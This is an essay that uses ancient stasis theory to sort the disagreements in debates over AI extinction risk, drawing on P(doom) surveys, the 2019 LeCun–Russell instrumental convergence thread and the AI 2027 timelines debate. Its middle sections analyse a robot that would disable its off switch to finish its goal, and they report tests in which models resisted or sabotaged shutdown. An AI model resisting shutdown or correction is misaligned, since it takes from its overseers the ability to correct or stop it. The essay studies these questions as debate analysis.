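# Locating the real points of disagreement in debates over catastrophic AI risk

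## The AI risk dispute and the four questions of stasis theory

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, which usually means human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. AI researchers have shared such estimates for years. The wider public took notice in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

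Other estimates run from almost nothing to near certainty. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists several. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the chance at 99.99%. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has said around 20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10% to 25%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, thinks catastrophe from AI is much less likely than nuclear war. In 2024 he put the chance below 0.01%, according to TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*. Yampolskiy's estimate is about ten thousand times LeCun's.

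Less famous researchers differ widely too. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them, and 1,321 gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organizers of an event at Harvard University asked their audience nearly the same question, the mean answer was 50.5%. Those people had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, which probably explains much of the difference.

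Part of this wide gap is only apparent, because these people are not all estimating the same thing. Hubinger's figure is for the death of everyone within ten years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's as the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", a description that some survivable disasters would fit. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned in September 2026 of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which is not the same as extinction. Still, wording cannot account for the whole gap, since the survey respondents all answered the same question, worded identically, and their answers lay far apart.

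People who agree on a number also disagree about what follows from it. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even a 5% chance of killing every human being would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the entire field. Amodei's estimate starts at 10%, yet he runs a company that builds the technology. Two people can differ over what will happen, what to call it, how much a given chance of it matters, or what anyone should do. Greek and Roman teachers of rhetoric had a method for telling such differences apart.

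### The two camps and their vocabulary

Worriers think a catastrophe from AI is likely enough that it should dominate planning. Yudkowsky and Soares are among the most insistent. Skeptics, such as LeCun, think such a catastrophe is very unlikely, far off or wrongly framed. Skeptics are not a fringe group. The Conversation asked five experts the title question of *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, and three said no.

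Many people belong to neither camp. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute without knowing how much he ought to worry. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes the debate as a stack of layers, with the arguments that come to mind immediately at the bottom, the common rejoinders above them, and the replies to those rejoinders above that. His main argument in a conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025 was that an AI could not want to kill everyone unless it had wants at all. He now describes his arguments that day as little more than bottom-layer ones. Counting layers is a fair way to measure how far an exchange has got, but it does not show what kind of question the two sides disagree about.

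Both sides use some technical terms. Strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can learn, adapt and act on its own at least as well as top humans at virtually everything. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly every mental task. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend, and a misaligned system pursues something else. In recursive self-improvement, as Fortune magazine (2026) explains it, AI systems take over meaningful parts of designing and training their successors. Worriers fear that capabilities would then grow faster than people could understand or monitor them. A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. Researchers have asked superforecasters and AI experts to estimate the same probabilities.

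### Stasis in the ancient courtroom

A stasis is the question that a dispute depends on and to which the two parties give opposed answers. The Greek word is related to standing. Dimock (2009), in *Creating Sites for Reasonable Discourse*, explains it as the point where motion stops and from which it can start again, so the word fits both the impasse between two speakers and the place where useful argument begins.

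The Greek rhetorician Hermagoras of Temnos was the first to name stasis and distinguish its four basic types. *Stasis*, a reference article from the French research laboratory ICAR, places him in the late second century BC, while Edlund's textbook chapter *Stasis Theory* has him teaching in Rome in the first. None of his books survives, so the theory is known from later works, including Cicero's *De Inventione* (80s BC), Quintilian's *Institutio Oratoria* (first century AD) and Hermogenes of Tarsus's *On Stasis* (second century AD). Cicero held that every controversy contains a question about a fact, a name, a class or an action.

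One of Quintilian's stock cases, slightly extended, raises all four questions. Money has gone missing from a temple, and a prosecutor accuses a man of sacrilege, saying he stole it.

He can deny that he took anything. That makes the dispute a question of fact, and the court will want witnesses.

The accused can instead admit taking the money but argue that, because it was private property, his crime is theft and not sacrilege. The parties now agree on what happened and face a question of definition. The prosecutor defines sacrilege as stealing anything from a sacred place, while the accused defines it as stealing something sacred. Each then attacks the other's definition, and Quintilian allows two serious grounds for doing so, that the definition is false or that it is too narrow.

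If the prosecutor's definition prevails, the man can still plead that he did right or deserves to be excused, which raises a question of quality. Quintilian mentions a defendant who gave a temple's offerings to a tyrant under compulsion. Such a defendant admits the act but denies that he is to blame for it.

Finally, the man can object that this court has no power to try him, or that this prosecutor has no right to bring the charge. Quintilian's translator calls this question "competence", and many modern accounts call it jurisdiction.

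Quintilian thought the sequence of fact, definition and quality was more than a teaching device. "Nature herself imposes this upon us," he wrote, because nobody can determine what a thing is, or of what kind it is, before establishing whether it is. The sequence is useful to someone following a dispute because a speaker who argues over a later question has granted the earlier ones, at least for the sake of argument. A man who pleads that a tyrant forced him to take the offerings cannot also maintain that he never touched them. He may say that he did not take them and that, if he had, it would have been under duress, but those are two defences, and the court needs to know which one it is judging.

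The parties may agree on a good deal before they reach the point at issue. ICAR's article quotes Quintilian's account of how he looked for that point when he prepared a case. The prosecutor says that the accused killed a man. The accused admits it, but says that the law permits killing an adulterer together with the adulteress. The prosecutor agrees that there is such a law, but denies that the two victims were guilty of adultery. This is the first time the parties contradict each other, and Quintilian passes over everything before it. The accused's justification seemed to have moved the argument on to quality, but the court must now decide whether two people committed adultery, which is a question of fact. A dispute can return to questions of fact in this way because a justification depends on facts of its own.

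Jurisdiction fits the sequence less well, because a defendant who challenges the court logically concedes nothing about the deed. Quintilian still listed it fourth among the tasks of the accuser, who must prove that something was done, that it was this particular act, that it was wrong, and that the charge is lawful. For the defence, he treated it as the last hope of someone who can neither deny the charge nor justify the act.

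### Why modern textbooks put policy fourth

Modern textbooks usually keep fact, definition and quality and replace jurisdiction with policy. In Edlund's version, the questions are whether the thing exists or happened, what to call it, whether it was good or bad, and what to do about it. Edlund cites Cicero's list in support, taking "action" to mean the course of action to adopt. Quintilian instead took it to mean legal action, including challenges to competence. The policy question therefore has weaker support in ancient sources than the other three.

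The change is still sensible, because criminal courts already end with a question about what to do. Dimock reproduces four questions from the Dutch code of criminal procedure, which a judge takes in order: whether there is proof of the fact, whether a provision of criminal law covers it, whether any circumstances exonerate the offender, and what sanction to impose. The final question matters even more in politics. In *Generalizing Stasis Theory for Everyday Use*, Kock (2011) wants to extend the ancient theory from trials to public controversies of all kinds, and observes that legal argument is about how to respond to past acts while political argument is mainly about future ones. Citizens judge those future acts by informal norms, such as advantage, justice and feasibility, which not everyone accepts or ranks alike. They also have no single judge whose competence a party might contest, and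 they must eventually act, if only by default.

Kock likens ordinary public debate to trench warfare, in which each side widens the front by attributing imaginary reasons and base motives to the other. He wants debaters and onlookers to look for the narrow area where the two sides actually disagree. Finding it may not produce agreement, because people can reasonably continue to interpret or rank values differently. But it may make debaters more persuasive. In a study of televised political debates by Kock and two colleagues, speakers who built their case on a single ground did significantly better with voting audiences than speakers who used several.

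Something like the old question of jurisdiction does persist in the AI debate, in quarrels over what may count as evidence.

### The four questions applied to AI

In the modern version, the four questions yield examples like these:

- **Fact:** Will AI kill everyone before 2050?
- **Definition:** If people live on in comfort but machines govern them for good, is that an existential catastrophe?
- **Quality:** Is a 5% chance of extinction tolerable in exchange for the benefits AI may bring?
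- **Policy:** Should governments slow the development of superintelligence, and if so, which governments?

As in the killing of the supposed adulterers, an answer to a later question often depends on a fact. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence to 2040. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposing a slowdown. "We can't pause," he said, "because the Chinese won't pause." Bessent's reason for this policy position is a prediction about China, which somebody could share while accepting everything the AI Futures Project believes about the dangers of superintelligence.

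In stasis theory, a prediction counts as a question of fact, even though nobody can yet look up the answer. Quintilian preferred to call this kind of question "conjecture" because that name covers whether a thing has been done, is being done or is likely to be done, while "fact" suggested to him only the past. A forecast that AI will kill everyone before 2050 describes an event that will either happen or not, whatever anyone calls it or feels about it. Until then, the parties have to argue from signs, as a court does when there were no witnesses.

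Hermogenes also recognised a class of questions "incapable of stasis", on which no real argument is possible because the answer is either obvious or undecidable. P(doom) arguably belongs among the undecidable ones. In the interview that Scribner cites, Hinton said that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts, which is to tie each one to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford notes that waiting is unsatisfactory when the forecast is the death of all humans, but he suggests that we might learn something about the larger risks by observing smaller losses of money or life from AI.

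A P(doom) given without a specified event or date comes close to what Hermogenes had in mind. But people derive that number from beliefs that evidence bears on and that two people can flatly contradict each other about, such as whether AI systems will soon take over most of the work of designing their successors, or whether a system can come out of training with aims its makers never intended.

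## How to break an exchange into claims and sort them

Two people with very different values of P(doom) have usually disagreed several times before they reach the number. Each has made a dozen smaller claims on the way, and the other accepts some of them. To find the stasis, take an exchange apart in this order:

1. Choose an exchange in which each side answers the other.
2. List each claim together with the reply to it.
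3. Restate each pair as one question, in words both speakers would accept, to which one says yes and the other no.
4. Assign the question to fact, definition, quality or policy.
5. Apply the dependency test: if the other side turned out to be right on this question, would the speaker's conclusion change?

Essays written separately make poor material, because an optimistic author and a pessimistic one often make compatible claims. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They then paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs about existential risk but only 26% of the pairs about AI's effect on human relationships, where most of the paired speakers were talking about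 different things.

Rhetoricians disagree about how much text should count as one claim. Many sort single sentences. Charney (2022), in *Stasis: Moving People to Action*, prefers paragraphs, because a writer developing one point often uses material that seems to belong to another. For example, someone arguing that climate change is real may describe lethal floods, and a sentence about the floods, read alone, would look like a claim about how bad climate change is. Online comments are harder to divide, because a single comment can make five separate points. The safest approach is to treat each point the other side answers as one claim.

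Restating the pair is harder than it looks. A good check, used by Koçak and colleagues, is to ask whether one person could hold both claims. If so, the claims don't conflict and there is nothing to sort. Their models first flagged a conflict between Paul Krugman, who said that current automation is no different in kind from past shifts, and Andrew Ng, who said that talk of aligning AGI distracts from immediate problems such as job losses. The models then found no premises on which the two disagreed.

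For the fourth step, Davidson College's *Entering into the Territory of a Controversy* has a useful checklist for each kind of question, though it calls fact "conjecture", quality "value" and policy "procedure". Charney adds typical vocabulary, such as "counts as" for definition and "should" for policy, and treats cause as a separate question. Keeping causes under fact, as the Davidson guide does, is simpler and loses little if the restated question makes clear that a cause is at issue. Vocabulary is only a first hint. For example, someone who says that a designer would have to be stupid to leave out a safeguard is predicting that designers will include it, even though "stupid" is a word of blame.

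The dependency test separates the questions a case depends on from those that don't affect it. Charney repeats a fellow lawyer's recollection of Abraham Lincoln, who would concede six points in a trial and win on the seventh, so an opponent who kept proving the first six was wasting his effort.

A question can be decisive for one speaker and incidental for the other, so the test should be applied to both. In Koçak and colleagues' reconstruction of two podcast interviews, LeCun supports his conclusion that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and manageable with three parallel arguments, and he could lose any one of them and keep the conclusion. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, and his premises form a single argument, so losing one would weaken his case more. Testing one question at a time makes every question look incidental for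 a speaker like LeCun, so it also helps to ask what he would conclude if he lost several together.

The same researchers ask whether each disagreement would dissolve if the speakers settled another one. They call it derivative if it would and a root if it would not. They found seven disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy, three of which were roots. The other four all derived from a single root, whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. On that question, LeCun forecasts that superintelligence will emerge gradually, while Yampolskiy forecasts that systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves. One person could easily believe both, so this root fails the researchers' own check.

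### The 2019 thread on switching machines off

On 26 September 2019, Scientific American's website published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an opinion piece by LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people expect clever machines to seek power because intelligence helped our primate ancestors dominate one another. They wrote that intelligence supplies only the means to a goal, and that AI had no need to evolve a survival instinct because it never went through natural selection. The piece also notes that female orangutans do not seek dominance, even though orangutans are intelligent.

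LeCun posted *Don't Fear the Terminator* on Facebook, and an argument followed. In the first reply reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a commenter named Elliot Olds pointed out that the article answered a fear the best-informed worriers did not hold. Those worriers think an AI would seek power and survival because both are useful for almost any goal, not because it has an instinct for them. This idea is known as instrumental convergence. In Olds's example, an AI whose goal is to make money on the stock market will resist being shut down because a shutdown would interfere with that goal, "unless we do something special to counteract this".

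Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, put the point mathematically. He imagined a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent chooses actions that lead, with given probabilities, to new situations and rewards. The agent is a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human in the model might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

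Russell did not write out the calculation. Let the coffee be worth 1, and let *p* be the probability that the human switches the robot off before the coffee arrives. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it ignores the human and 1 if it presses the button first. Pressing is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero, even though nothing in the model resembles hatred or ambition.

Yoshua Bengio, like LeCun a pioneer of neural networks, asked LeCun for his response. LeCun gave five:

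- The robot's wish to survive would disappear once it had delivered the coffee.
- Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms.
- Only someone incompetent would leave out a way to add further terms later.
- The machine would remain vulnerable to physical attack.
- A second machine, built solely to neutralize the first, would win given similar computing resources.

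He said he fully understood instrumental convergence, but thought it relevant only in "a fantasy world" where people could design superintelligence but forget to include safeguards.

Zador disputed the calculation itself, arguing that killing people is risky because they retaliate, or might build protector robots. In the notation above, pressing the button has a probability *q* of ruining the errand, so the robot can expect 1 − *q* from pressing and should press only if *q* is smaller than *p*. Russell's model sets *q* at zero. Zador thought that in the real world killing humans would almost never be the best strategy. Russell replied that this was like denying that 2 + 2 = 4 on the grounds that one of the 2s might have been a 3. Russell can be right about his model and Zador about the world. Zador had also suggested that an all-powerful robot could protect its off switch with a forcefield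 and leave people alone. This did not reassure Russell, because a machine that nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent.

Nobody appears to have published a sorting of this thread, or of the wider debate, by the questions of stasis theory. The assignments in the table and elsewhere are original analysis, and another reader might place some pairs differently. The rows roughly follow the order of the thread.

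| Claim and reply | Question both could accept | Kind | Whose conclusion depends on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun and Zador: intelligence brings no drive to dominate. Olds and Russell: almost any goal gives a machine a reason to survive. | Would a capable machine without safeguards resist being switched off, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct? | Fact | Russell's. LeCun has safeguards in reserve. |
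| LeCun: only a fool would omit safeguards. Mallah and Russell: there are too many caveats to list, and companies already build machines with the wrong objectives. | Will designers install adequate safeguards before machines become dangerous? | Fact | Both |
| LeCun: a specialized machine would stop a rogue one. Bengio, interpreting Russell: the defender could be misaligned too. | Would defensive AI reliably contain a rogue system? | Fact | Neither, taken alone |
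| Zador: killing people is almost never the best plan. Russell: it is in the model, and a blocked off switch is bad enough. | Would a capable machine often gain by attacking people? | Fact | Zador's, probably |
| Russell: researchers must stop building machines around fixed objectives. LeCun: the problem is one of law, economics and ethics, and has nothing to do with AI as such. | Should AI researchers change the way they specify objectives? | Policy | Neither: each answer follows from the safeguards question |
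| Bengio: LeCun and Zador are satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, and Russell is not. No one answers. | Is a 0.1% chance of failure tolerable? | Quality | Unknown |
| Zador: killer robots distract from more serious issues. Bengio: it is not too early to start thinking about them. | Should researchers work on this risk now? | Policy | Neither: each answer follows from the questions of fact |
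| LeCun: Facebook changed its objective when bad effects appeared. Russell: it had already used the wrong one on billions of people. | Will people correct a bad objective before the harm is irreversible? | Fact | Both |
| LeCun: existential threats have to be designed as such. Russell: nobody designed climate change. | Can people create an existential threat by accident? | Fact, if both agree that climate change counts as one | LeCun's |
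| LeCun: with no design for an autonomous machine, the argument is idle. Russell: it applies to any system that optimizes a fixed objective. | Can reasoning about unbuilt machines count as evidence? | Jurisdiction | LeCun's, possibly |

(Richard Mallah, in the second row, was another commenter.)

LeCun's first reply to Bengio changed the main dispute from whether self-protective drives arise to whether designers would easily prevent them. He did not deny that a coffee robot without safeguards would protect itself, but he said that this drive would be temporary and that competent designers would prevent any trouble, a possibility Olds had left open with the word "unless". Both questions are factual, so a tally of the third column would not show the change, and the restated question has to include it.

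Neither side fully dropped the earlier question. Russell returned to it, saying that arguing about built-in emotions was "completely missing the point", and LeCun used the same phrase in reply. LeCun also argued that instrumental subgoals drive behavior much more weakly than hardwired objectives, since otherwise orangutans would be domineering. This is weak evidence, because orangutans show that an intelligent creature can lack a drive to dominate but reveal little about a machine built to maximize one quantity. LeCun was offering two defences at once, as the man in Quintilian's temple case could.

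Near the end, LeCun listed what he thought they agreed on. Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives, must do so whenever bad effects emerge, and should have an easy way to train the details. He suggested that the remaining risk was accidentally producing powerful systems with objectives that were badly designed and "(somehow) un-modifiable". Bengio replied that smarter agents exploit a flawed objective more easily and do more damage when they do, which leaves little time to react.

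The word "somehow" reopens the first question, and Russell's calculation supplies a mechanism. A robot that cares only about coffee would expect less of it if someone changed its objective or switched it off, so it has a reason to resist both. Bengio had come close to this point when he warned of systems that could foil attempts to set their objectives, and LeCun had answered that equally powerful AI systems could set them. In the table, LeCun's conclusion does not depend on whether machines would resist being switched off, because he can fall back on safeguards. But one of his main safeguards is the ability to change the machine's objective, and a machine that resists being switched off may resist that too. The dependency test is therefore worth repeating after the last reply.

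The sixth row shows that unstated premises are another source of error. Bengio guessed that LeCun and Zador thought a 0.1% chance of failure was acceptable, but neither ever said so, and the conversation moved on. Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests left unstated 42.5% of their evaluative premises and 39.7% of their definitional ones, but only about 9% of their factual ones. A list of explicit claims and replies will therefore tend to undercount questions of quality and definition.

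Parts of the thread are out of date. In 2019 LeCun could say that essentially no AI system was autonomous, since they all carried out what they had learned in training and could not spontaneously deviate from it. By March 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* could mention in passing that AI systems increasingly operate as autonomous agents. EA Crux Project's *Instrumental Convergence*, a secondary compilation, lists later tests in which models resisted or sabotaged their own shutdown. These results support Olds and Russell on the first question. They also count somewhat against LeCun's view that simple terms in the objective would easily prevent such behavior, since the developers presumably did not want it. They do not settle whether developers will have better safeguards by the time a failure would be catastrophic, which both men's conclusions depended on.

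### Checking the sorting with a second coder

One person's sorting may reflect that person's sympathies. The usual remedy is to have two people sort the same list independently and then measure how much they agree.

The simple percentage of agreement is misleading, because two coders who both put most things under fact will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

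Here *p*ₒ is the share of pairs on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned categories at random, in the same proportions that coder actually used.

In an invented example, two coders sort 40 pairs and agree on 30, so *p*ₒ is 0.75. The first coder puts 16 pairs under fact and 8 under each of the other three questions. The second puts 20 under fact, 8 under definition, 6 under quality and 6 under policy. By chance, both would choose fact with probability 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. The other three categories add 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03, which makes *p*ₑ 0.30. Kappa is then 0.45 / 0.70, or about 0.64, which means the coders achieved about 64% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

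The ten pairs on which the coders differ deserve more attention than the score. Often the restated question will contain two questions. The exchange about climate change is a likely example, because one coder might think it is about whether accidents can threaten humanity, while another might think it is about what counts as an existential threat. Splitting the row into one row for each question would satisfy both coders.

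Koçak and colleagues come closest to a published coding of the whole debate, although they did not use stasis theory. Two language models coded the arguments independently, and a third reviewed their output and made the final decision. Where both models found the same conflict in a pair of arguments about existential risk, they gave it the same type 84.6% of the time. On whether a disagreement was root or derivative, both matched the final decision 72.5% of the time. The researchers did not correct these figures for chance. If each model used the categories about as often as the final results did, kappa would be roughly 0.8 for type and only about 0.4 for root or derivative. On that rough estimate, judging what kind of question a dispute raises is much more reliable than judging whether one disagreement depends on another. Human analysts will probably have similar trouble with the dependency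 test.

Two doctoral students also checked the extracted arguments and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. They checked only whether the models had captured what each speaker argued, not how the models had classified the disagreements.

The podcast results suggest that the 2019 thread was typical in being mostly about fact. Three of Koçak and colleagues' categories concern questions of fact. Causes made up 40.1% of root disagreements on existential risk, forecasts 25.7%, and claims about the present or past 19.0%, for a total of about 85%. Evaluations made up 11.1%, and definitions about 4%. Claims about the present and past were the largest group of premises, at 38.6%, so speakers disputed them much less often than they made them.

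Some of this pattern may come from the method. Most of the paired speakers had never responded to each other, and all were guests of one host, whose show leans towards science and technology. The scheme also has no category for policy or jurisdiction. The models flagged a few disputes over whether some kind of evidence gives valid grounds for belief, and the researchers counted these as evaluative.

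### Ruling out ignorance and misunderstanding

Some apparent disagreements would end if one side properly understood the other's argument. Russell suspected this was true of LeCun. He had told Vanity Fair, "People have explained this to LeCun in very simple terms," in a passage that LeCun pasted into the thread. But LeCun had just summarized the argument accurately, including the point that a robot cannot fetch coffee if it is dead. Someone who can restate an argument in terms its author would accept, and then explain why they think it fails, is not rejecting it out of ignorance.

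Bengio's summary of the thread tested everyone's understanding in a similar way. Zador agreed with much of it. LeCun corrected one detail, saying his defensive machines would be like police rather than soldiers and would have authority only over other AI systems. A neutral summary that both sides had a chance to correct is good evidence that they understand each other.

Ignorance might still explain a good deal of disagreement among people less prominent than these. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts, mostly academic researchers, how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety. About 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight, which means methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. A third had at most heard of even the alignment problem. The abstract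 gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but that figure counts only those who said they knew it well or fairly well.

Field also asked the respondents questions close to the two main ones in the thread. About half (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, and 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Only 15% of those who knew about scalable oversight agreed with the second statement, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

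The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI read about it, and some become safety researchers. The survey included a few such researchers, most recruited through the fellowship program that funded the work. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed responded, and people interested in the subject were probably more likely to respond.

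Field's survey also included an experiment that bears more directly on this. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of four short passages to read. Three warned about AI or other technologies, including one by Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough for Field to claim an effect. The passages took only a few minutes to read, and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey. Even so, if people were skeptical mainly because they hadn't encountered the argument, reading it should have changed their opinions more.

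Longer exposure to the arguments had more effect on a different audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, reports surveys of people at Harvard before and after an hour-long event in March 2026. Soares spent about 13 minutes presenting the argument from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies go largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

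That jump looks larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the medians are the midpoints of neighboring ranges, so the smallest possible move in the middle of the scale was 20 points. The mean rose by only about six points, to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents did not change their answer. There was no comparison group, and the self-selected audience may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the two researchers.

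The most useful result is that nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Before the event, people who knew the arguments gave much the same estimates as people who did not, which is evidence against the idea that skeptics are simply uninformed. Ten experts are too few to prove anything, but their steadiness fits what happened when specialists on both sides spent months examining one another's reasons and, as Koçak and colleagues note, hardly converged.

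## Disagreement about fact: how fast AI will advance and spread

Most of LeCun's disagreements with Yampolskiy stem from the question of how fast AI will advance. A simple test is to ask both sides for predictions over the same few years, with dates and in terms an outsider could check. If the predictions differ, people can wait and see who was right. If they match, the two sides must disagree about later years or about the causes at work, and waiting a few years may not settle the dispute.

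Two works from April 2025 are good cases for trying the test, because each is a well-known statement of its side. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research within about two years. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did.

### Two causal models

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. Several of them work at the AI Futures Project, which has since named the milestones on the way. Their causal model runs like this:

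1. AI takes over coding. At the milestone called Automated Coder, a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
2. AI acquires research taste, the judgment of which experiments are worth running. At the milestone called Superhuman AI Researcher, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI.
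3. The AI researchers build better AI researchers, which build better ones in turn, so progress accelerates.
4. Superintelligence arrives, and the rest of the world changes soon afterwards.

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence within 2027. Its authors did not think this was the typical outcome, and they later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year but their medians were later. The launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, suggests treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which would leave about a one in five chance of even faster progress.

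The argument depends most on the third step. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes this step as a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labor, which raises the total research effort and so produces more capable AI. The loop exists as soon as AI helps with research at all, so the important question is whether it is strong enough to keep accelerating when the supply of computing power stays fixed. Improvements also get harder to find, and if the difficulty grows faster than the extra labor, progress slows even though machines are doing the work.

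Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, begin from the history of earlier technologies and divide the path from laboratory to society into stages:

1. Invention: researchers develop new methods, such as large language models.
2. Innovation: companies turn the methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in.
3. Adoption: people and businesses decide to use the products.
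4. Adaptation: organizations, professions and laws change so that society can make full use of the technology.

Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention does little to speed up the later stages. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, as reported in Prospect, include AI systems for predicting conditions such as sepsis, which often failed when hospitals tried them in real wards. Another is self-driving cars, which took far longer than their developers expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road. The pair therefore expect transformative effects to take decades. They describe this as their median outcome and did not try to put probabilities on it.

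The two sides disagree less about how much AI will eventually change the world than the titles of their work suggest. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) called AI transformative on the scale of the Industrial Revolution and added, "We're not AI skeptics." He and Kapoor are still skeptical of the superintelligence scenario, but they don't predict that AI will stall, and readers who assume they do will misread most of their work.

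### The workshop that looked for a disagreement

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a closed workshop on the automation of AI research. Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027*, Kapoor, and the researcher Nicholas Carlini attended. They looked for near-term predictions on which the two camps strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint article from conversations with both camps, and the others revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

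Its main predictions were these:

- By 2027 or 2028, a single AI system might match or beat expert humans on every capability benchmark cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.
- At the end of 2029, AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website.
- Until strong AGI arrives, automating parts of AI research will speed up the whole, but not dramatically, because something else will become the bottleneck.
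- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Early that year the world will look much as it did in 2025, people will still do most jobs, and AI systems "will not be able to independently discover new science".
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

They also agreed that if someone did develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the world would not be normal at all, and Narayanan and Kapoor's framework would have failed or stopped being useful.

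Some of this agreement is weak. Two of the predictions concern what "might" happen, which people with very different expectations can accept. "Probably not before 2029" is firmer, but someone who puts the chance of strong AGI by then at 45% can endorse it, and so can someone who puts it at 1%. The *AI 2027* authors said that they agreed "only barely". Their median dates for strong AGI at the time were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Eli Lifland, while Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it any time soon. Asking both groups for probabilities would have shown a large gap on this point.

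The two sides also had different reasons for predicting that AI would soon master the benchmarks. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted it because they thought benchmarks were poor measures of real work, and they expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. *AI 2027* also acknowledged this gap but treated it as smaller, and used some tests of research engineering as important evidence of how soon AI research would be automated. If AI mastered every benchmark tomorrow, both predictions would be correct, and neither side would have a reason to move towards the other.

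### How the predictions stand in December 2026

The benchmark prediction is on course to come true. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, one of the tests the joint article names, was 8% in early 2025. Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% with tools when it introduced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

Recent mathematical results count against the prediction about new science. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about the limits of approximate computation, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*. That same month OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. According to Anthropic's announcement, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

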